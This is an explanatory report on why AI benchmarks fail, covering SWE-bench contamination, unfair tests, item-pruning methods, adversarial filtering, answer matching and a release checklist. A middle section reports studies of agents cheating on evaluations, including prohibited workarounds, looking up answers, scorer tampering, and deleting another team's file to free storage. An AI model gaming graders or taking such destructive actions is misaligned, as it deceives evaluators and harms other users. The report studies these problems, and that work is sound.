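Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that weak tests had let agents pass without a correct fix on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That is only 26 tasks, but many leaderboard entries have scores within a few tasks of each other. As a result, 24% of the top 50 positions were wrong. False passes at this rate hardly affect the conclusion that agents can fix many real bugs, but they make small differences in rank nearly meaningless.

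### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) ran a partial-input test on SWE-bench Verified. It gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the project's name and the issue text, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. An answer had to exactly match the path of a file in the developer's fix. OpenAI's o3 got 76% right. The projects have 764 Python files on average, so blind guessing would almost never work.

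Copying explains part of this result, because the issue itself gives the path in 27% of the items. o3 got 70% of the other items right, which implies that it got about 92% right when the issue gave the path.

The 70% is harder to interpret. It could come from contamination or from ordinary knowledge of a well-known project, since a programmer who has worked on Django, a toolkit for building websites, could probably guess from a complaint about usernames which file checks them.

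To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues repeated the test on other issues. The last column below gives the average of their published figures for all ten models.

| Source of the issues | o3, all issues | o3, path not given | Ten models, path not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 56.8% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% | 39.0% |
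| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% | 37.4% |

The 18-point drop between the second and third rows points to contamination, because the projects are the same and only the issues are newer. But it could have other causes. For instance, developers may have moved files since the models were trained, which would make their training data on the projects out of date.

Liang and colleagues' figures give little support for their further conclusion that models are biased towards the twelve SWE-bench projects. If models knew those projects unusually well, they should have done much better on new issues from them than on issues from other popular projects, but the average scores are less than 2 points apart.

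In a more direct test of memory, models saw only the lines of code just before each passage the developer had changed. They didn't see the issue, so hints in its text can't explain their answers. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the items, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Some of these passages are probably short and predictable, and the researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no comparison figure for new code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts reveal an issue piece by piece and look in the model's replies for details they haven't shown it yet.

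Knowing which file is faulty makes the task much smaller, though the agent still has to fix the bug, and in the real test it can search the code for the file anyway. *RepoMirage* (2026) counted the files that agents opened in the SWE-bench Verified tasks they solved. GPT-5 opened a single file in 53.8% of them and no more than three in 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 opened nearly four on average. Because agents can solve so many tasks after opening so few files, SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that a model can reason about how the parts of a large program fit together. Opening few files isn't a fault in itself, since going straight to the right one can be a sign of skill.

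### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, published in February 2026, mostly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details specific to the developer's solution. For example, the tests for one item from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that gives the function another name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the issue described. One item describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests check for three because the developer had fixed three at once.

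The audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If nobody could pass these without inside knowledge, and every other task was fair, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so there was little room left to improve without inside knowledge.

Unfair tests seem to be a bigger problem in SWE-bench Verified than weak ones, affecting 82 tasks compared with 26. But the two counts come from different searches, and OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up and weak ones least likely.

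GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced a setting with that name, which suggests contamination rather than a shortcut in the item.

### What replaced SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of these unfair tests and evidence that models had memorised some solutions. It recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's checks had found much less contamination in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

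OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months later, in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the problem to the use, once again, of tasks from real software projects, which were often too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

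OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones people trust. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which also found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some were unsolvable because their tests required the exact class names the developer had chosen.

No single benchmark has taken over. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI has asked other researchers to build new ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still describes the old benchmark but now labels it "Flawed". *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every coding leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes any hidden requirements in the tests, the results of checks for leaked solutions and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks.

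### Flawed tests and cheating

An agent that stays silent in τ-bench, or applies a fix it read in the issue, hasn't broken any rule. If it gets undeserved credit, the test is at fault. An agent cheats when it does something its instructions forbid or that it should know its user wouldn't accept, such as altering the tests that grade it.

A single run can involve both a flawed benchmark and a cheating agent. SWE-Lancer left its tests open to change, which is a flaw even if no agent ever changes them. An agent that did change them would also be cheating. The case is less clear when an agent looks up the developer's fix in a project's history. The benchmark should have removed the fix, but whether the agent cheated depends on what it had been told.

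How often models cheat on cybersecurity tasks can depend heavily on their instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions, once per combination, and audited every run. With no instruction against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. In the other passes, they found the answer instead of working it out. Under the strictest instructions against cheating, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

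Telling the models not to cheat stopped most of what the audit had counted as cheating. That share could fairly be blamed on an open environment and incomplete rules, but the remaining 8.5% can't be. Four models cheated more after a warning, though this may have been chance, since they had only one attempt per task.

The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar result when the rules were clear from the start. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests used workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited, although each task had a defined route to the solution.

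The best comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker's home page with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

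| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates show very large differences between models, so the way the scenarios are built can't be the only cause of cheating. But the rates don't transfer directly to other tests. A model that always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest has a rate of 8%, the same as one that cheats 8% of the time in every scenario. A low rate also doesn't make a model's scores on other benchmarks reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra almost never cheats, but it would still get credit for a SWE-bench item whose issue contains the solution.

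According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, as well as tampering with the scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent would have received full marks on a benchmark that measured only free space.

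## Does removing or rewriting the easy items repair a test?

When a benchmark turns out to have a shortcut, the easiest remedy is to delete the items that allow it. Nobody has to write new items, and people have already checked the ones that stay. Choosing what to delete is harder than it sounds, because the fault can lie in the set as a whole rather than in any single item. For example, answers that start with "nothing" give a shortcut if they are nearly always true across the set. Some of those true answers can stay if enough other items have false answers that start with "nothing".

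### Pruning TruthfulQA

Namjoo and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Audit-Prune, to correct this kind of imbalance. They used it on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, where their six features of style separated true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.715. The algorithm works like this:

1. Fit the classifier to all the pairs of answers. This gives each feature a weight, which shows how much the classifier relies on it.
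2. For each pair, measure how far the true answer differs from the false one on each feature, in standard deviations.
3. Multiply each difference by the size of the feature's weight and add up the results, counting only differences in the same direction as the average for the whole set. The sum is the pair's score.
4. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier and repeat until the AUC is no higher than a chosen target, here 0.53.
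5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that leave the AUC at or below the target.

Suppose true answers tend to have more negations and more words, and negation has a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.2. If a pair's true answer is two standard deviations higher than its false answer on negation and one higher on length, the pair scores 1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. A pair whose true answer has fewer negations and fewer words than the false one scores zero. The algorithm doesn't target that pair for removal, because both clues point to the false answer.

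On TruthfulQA, the algorithm cut the 790 pairs to 387 and then restored 89, which left 476. The refitting was essential, because a simpler version that scored every pair once, at the start, could not get the AUC below 0.583.

The final AUC was 0.528, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%, close to guessing. Both figures come from the six features the algorithm was built to suppress, so other clues may remain. For a more independent check, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine stronger classifiers on the full set and on the pruned one, then tested them on the 131 pairs in which the false answers had the negations and hedges. Training on the pruned set clearly helped five of the nine. For example, the accuracy of one built on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. That is still no better than guessing, so pruning seems to have stopped this classifier from being misled without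 helping it recognise the truth.

Pruning mostly preserved the model rankings. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between scores on the pruned and full sets was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% had a lower correlation than the pruned set. A good repair should change the order if some models had gained more than others from the clue, so a perfect correlation isn't the goal. The models range from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B, so the result is weak evidence of how pruning would reorder today's leading models.

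Pruning also changed what the test covers. The pruned set keeps 12 of the 13 pairs on advertising, but only 6 of the 22 on superstitions, 3 of the 16 on nutrition and 1 of the 10 on politics. Namjoo and colleagues call the removals broad because all 37 of TruthfulQA's categories keep at least one pair, but six pairs give very little evidence of whether a model repeats superstitions. The shorter test is also less precise. For a model that gets 70% right, the margin of error grows from about 3.2 points to 4.1.

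### Removing whatever models find easy

Unlike Audit-Prune, AFLite, an algorithm from 2020, doesn't need anyone to name the clues first. It uses a language model, called the adversary, to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the items and uses each one to predict the labels of the items it wasn't trained on. If most of these classifiers get an item right, AFLite removes it. It repeats the process until there is little left to remove.

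Namjoo and colleagues also ran AFLite on TruthfulQA, and at the same size of 476 pairs it left an AUC of 0.603. They acknowledge that the comparison favours Audit-Prune because it targets the six features used to measure the result.

A bigger problem is that AFLite can't distinguish items that contain a clue from items the adversary answers by understanding them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 models as adversaries to filter four benchmarks, including SNLI and MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45% (chance is 33%).

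The order of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. When a model served as the adversary, its rank usually fell by several places and never rose. Some reshuffling was inevitable, because scores between 35% and 45% are close enough that a few items can change the order, but that doesn't explain why the adversary nearly always fell.

Filtering also kept the items that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI item in the test, and the stronger the adversary, the less these people agreed on the remaining items. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

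Wrong labels are a particular danger for any filter that removes the items models get right, because a good model will usually "fail" a mislabelled item and the filter will then keep it. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have the wrong label, and a filter removes four fifths of the other 950 because models get them right. This leaves 190 sound items and 50 mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 21%.

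*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) acknowledges this risk, and its attempt to find and remove wrong labels didn't work well. SMART filtering removes a multiple-choice item if seven leading open models of 2024 all answer it correctly with more than 80% confidence, though it keeps a random tenth of these items. It also removes items that all seven models answer correctly, at the same confidence threshold, when they see only the options and not the question. It then drops half of each group of very similar items.

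| Benchmark | Items before | Items after | Too easy | Answerable from the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 64.4% | 3.5% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 35.0% | 4.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 27.6% | 0% |

SMART filtering treats the few items in the last column as contaminated, though contamination is only one possible explanation. Most of the items it removes are easy ones, and easy items aren't a fault in a valid test.

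The ranking of 29 models hardly changed, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.98. This was almost guaranteed, because deleting an item that every model gets right lowers every model's count of correct answers by one. On MMLU, Qwen2-72B's lead over Llama 3.1 70B fell from about 253 items out of 14,042 to 232 out of 8,000. The lead grew from 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points only because the test had fewer items, so the increase doesn't show that the shorter test separates the models better.

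There is some evidence that SMART filtering improved ARC. The correlation between ARC scores and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of replies, rose from 0.783 to 0.845 after filtering. The correlation barely changed for MMLU and CommonsenseQA. SMART filtering therefore looks like a good way to save computing time, but it mostly doesn't seem to repair the tests.

### Writing items to fool a model

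Benchmark makers can also use a model as an adversary while people are still writing the items. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the inference test ANLI this way. Each worker saw a passage and a target label, and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and up to ten in later rounds. If they fooled the model, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. The test includes only items that fooled the model and whose labels were confirmed by these checks.

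In one item, the passage defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. Sentence B is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The right answer is contradiction, but the model answered entailment.

The adversary was BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in each of the second and third. A randomly chosen model from the group classified each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. Confirmed model errors occurred on 18% of the sentences in the first round and 8–9% in the other two.

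Nie and colleagues' own results show why the choice of adversary matters. These are the scores of three models, all trained on the same data, including ANLI's training items:

| Model | MultiNLI | Round 1 (adversary: BERT) | Round 2 (adversary: RoBERTa) | Round 3 (adversary: RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

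RoBERTa leads XLNet by 6 points in the first round but trails it by about 2 points in the second and 4 in the third, the rounds where RoBERTa was the adversary. The second-round gap is within the noise, and the third round also used more varied texts, but the overall swing is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who saw only the second- and third-round results would probably choose the wrong model.

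Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to the whole approach. If a test contains only items that the adversary failed, a new model can rank first by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the items it would get wrong may never have entered the test. The method also leaves out whatever the adversary already does well, even if that is a large part of the ability. A benchmark built this way will be difficult at first, but it may no longer represent the task it is named after.

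These objections have some reasonable replies. People confirmed ANLI's labels, and Nie and colleagues intended to keep collecting items in new rounds with new adversaries, so that the test would not stay tied to one model. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) labels the items in ANLI's three development sets by the kinds of inference they require, so users can at least see what those sets cover. Phang and colleagues found that ANLI was harder for all the models they tested, not just the adversaries. They don't reject the method but suggest combining several adversaries, although that would not stop a filter from favouring disputed items.

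The unfairness to BERT and RoBERTa also matters less now that they are no longer competing with newer models. For a current model, ANLI is an old, fairly hard test with fewer giveaway clues than MultiNLI. The complaint about coverage still applies, because the items that BERT and RoBERTa got right are still missing from the test. Bowman and Dahl would keep an ordinary benchmark for regular use and hold occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems, to see which is hardest to fool.

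### Replacing the wrong answers

In *HellaSwag* (2019), a test of common sense, a model has to choose the right ending for a short description. Adversarial filtering changes only the wrong endings. A language model writes them, a group of classifiers tries to tell them from the real ones, and an algorithm replaces those that the classifiers spot easily. People then remove any "wrong" ending that seems realistic. Its predecessor, *SWAG* (2018), used simpler classifiers, four small models that looked only at style, such as the length of an ending or its pattern of common words.

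This approach targets clues directly, so it avoids deleting items merely because a model solves them as intended. But it removes only the clues that its classifiers can find. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HellaSwag's endings without the descriptions, and the model chose the correct ending 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Other researchers had already tried to repair HellaSwag by selecting a cleaner subset called GoldenSwag. Models did worse on this subset when prompted with only the endings, which suggested that the repair had worked. After training, however, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on it without the description, which shows that the clues are still there. The 6-point rise may not mean much, because Chandak and colleagues trained on a benchmark's own training items where it had them and on half of its test items where it didn't.

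MMLU-Pro, with its extra model-written distractors, shows what can happen when a benchmark maker adds wrong answers instead of replacing them. Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker, which also looks for writing errors, on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro:

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of ten models | 79% | 63% |
| Items found online | 45% | 24% |
| Items with a surface clue in the options | 12% | 12% |
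| Items with implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
| Items with more than one right option | 10% | 22% |

One question is about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The stored answer is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change". These mean the same thing, so a model that works out the physics correctly still has to guess which one is scored as correct.

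Faults like this account for some of the lower scores. If a model that knows the answer picks at random between two right options, it loses half of the affected items, or about 5 points on MMLU and 11 on MMLU-Pro. On that rough estimate, right options marked as wrong could account for about 6 points of the 16-point gap between the two averages. The tool's counts are also approximate, because language models do the judging and agree only moderately with people on writing errors.

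The implausible distractors have the opposite effect. They leave a test-taker fewer real alternatives, which may help explain why MMLU-Pro is easier than MMLU to answer without seeing the question.

Asking a model to rewrite faulty items doesn't yet solve the problem either. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B TruthfulQA items with a list of the writing errors in each. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error.

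### Taking the options away

If the clues come from the answer options, a test can leave the options out. In answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same thing as a reference answer. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to be able to solve the problem.

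Chandak and colleagues measured how well different scoring methods agree with the truth, using Scott's π:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which two gradings agree, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given the share of items marked right. If half of the items are marked right in each grading, P_e is 0.5. Agreement on 95% of items then gives π = (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.9.

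They began with MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows how closely each method's results agreed with the program's for Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems.

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 grades the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
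| Qwen3 1.7B compares the written answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 compares the written answer with the reference | 0.98 |

When the model judged each option separately, it scored about 50%, almost the same as the 52% from answer matching. But the low π shows that the two methods often gave credit for different problems, so a plausible total score did not guarantee that the scoring was sound.

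The 0.26 for multiple choice may reflect luck as well as grading error, because the model attempts each problem twice, once with the options and once without, and could do better on one attempt by chance. But luck alone wouldn't explain why 85% of the disagreements were problems the model got right only in multiple choice.

Chandak and colleagues needed human graders for questions whose answers are words, so two people graded about 800 responses from four models on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. As a grader, Qwen3-4B agreed with the human grades nearly as well as the two people agreed with each other, and larger models were within the range of human disagreement.

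This is strong evidence that a model can do the comparison. But the people were mostly doing the same job as the model, checking a response against a stored answer in subjects where they often weren't experts. Their agreement doesn't show that the stored answer is right.

The change of format affected both scores and rankings. On the GPQA Diamond questions suited to the new format, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models, and the best of the 17 models scored about 60%. Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply in the ranking, while several GPT models rose. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how much current models could still improve on these questions.

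Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek V3 as the grader. Models wrote longer responses when they were given options, often because they solved the problem first and started again if their answer wasn't listed.

The larger problem is that many questions have to be dropped, because they make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is correct?") or have several good answers. An automatic screen cut MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the two graders accepted only 493 of the 800 they sampled from those. Law, history and psychology lost the most, so science and mathematics make up more of the converted test. The method doesn't suit translation, summaries or proofs at all, because good answers can differ too much from the stored one.

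Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the grader with a vague answer or a list of several possible answers. Answer matching removes the clues in the options, which is a substantial improvement, but as with any open-ended question, the answer doesn't show how the model found it.

### What 445 benchmarks do

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark makers take precautions that would prevent these faults. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522 by screening out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark. Then 29 experts read these and kept 445.

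For each paper, an expert answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims. Two experts independently reviewed a sample of 46 papers. Their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages below are approximate.

- 78% of the papers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
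- 43% used newly handwritten items, 43% reused items from other benchmarks and 31% had language models generate items. Many did more than one of these.
- 12% chose their items purely because they were easy to get, and another 27% did so in part.
- 40% used multiple choice for at least some items.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

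Convenient items can make a test easier in ways people may overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers people can work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses its problems provides little evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers.

The paper makes eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Benchmark makers should define the ability, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability. For GSM8K, this would mean studying the models' mistakes, which its makers didn't do, and perhaps accepting an expression as an answer, so that a slip in arithmetic doesn't count against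 a model's reasoning.

The list is sensible, but none of the checklists includes a test for shortcuts in which the designer hides part of the input and sees whether a program can still find the answer. The closest advice is to analyse errors, but that would miss shortcuts because they produce right answers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some of the most prominent ones.

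### Checks to run before release

A designer can run most of the useful checks in a few days, and each would have caught a fault in a well-known benchmark or in an attempt to repair one.

1. Score a program that does nothing and another that always gives the same answer. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that sent only empty replies beat one based on GPT-4o.
2. Hide each part of the input that the task should need, and train a classifier on what remains. Prompting a model isn't enough, as GoldenSwag shows.
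3. Write some items in which the suspected clue points to the wrong answer. The six-feature classifier that scored 69% on TruthfulQA got every such item wrong.
4. Report accuracy separately for items that a trivial rule can solve. In the beaker test, a score of about 75% hid an accuracy of 3% on the hard items.
5. If a model helps to select the items, use several models from different developers, and don't use those models to judge how hard the test is. Phang and colleagues found that a filter nearly always hurt its own adversary most.
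6. After deleting items, compare the result with random subsets of the same size and count what is left in each category. TruthfulQA's rankings mostly survived pruning, but most of its questions about superstitions didn't.
7. After adding or rewriting items, have people check the answer key again. The share of items with more than one right option roughly doubled between MMLU and MMLU-Pro.
8. Work out the smallest difference between models that the test can detect. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand items are enough to tell 80% from 81%, but telling 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.
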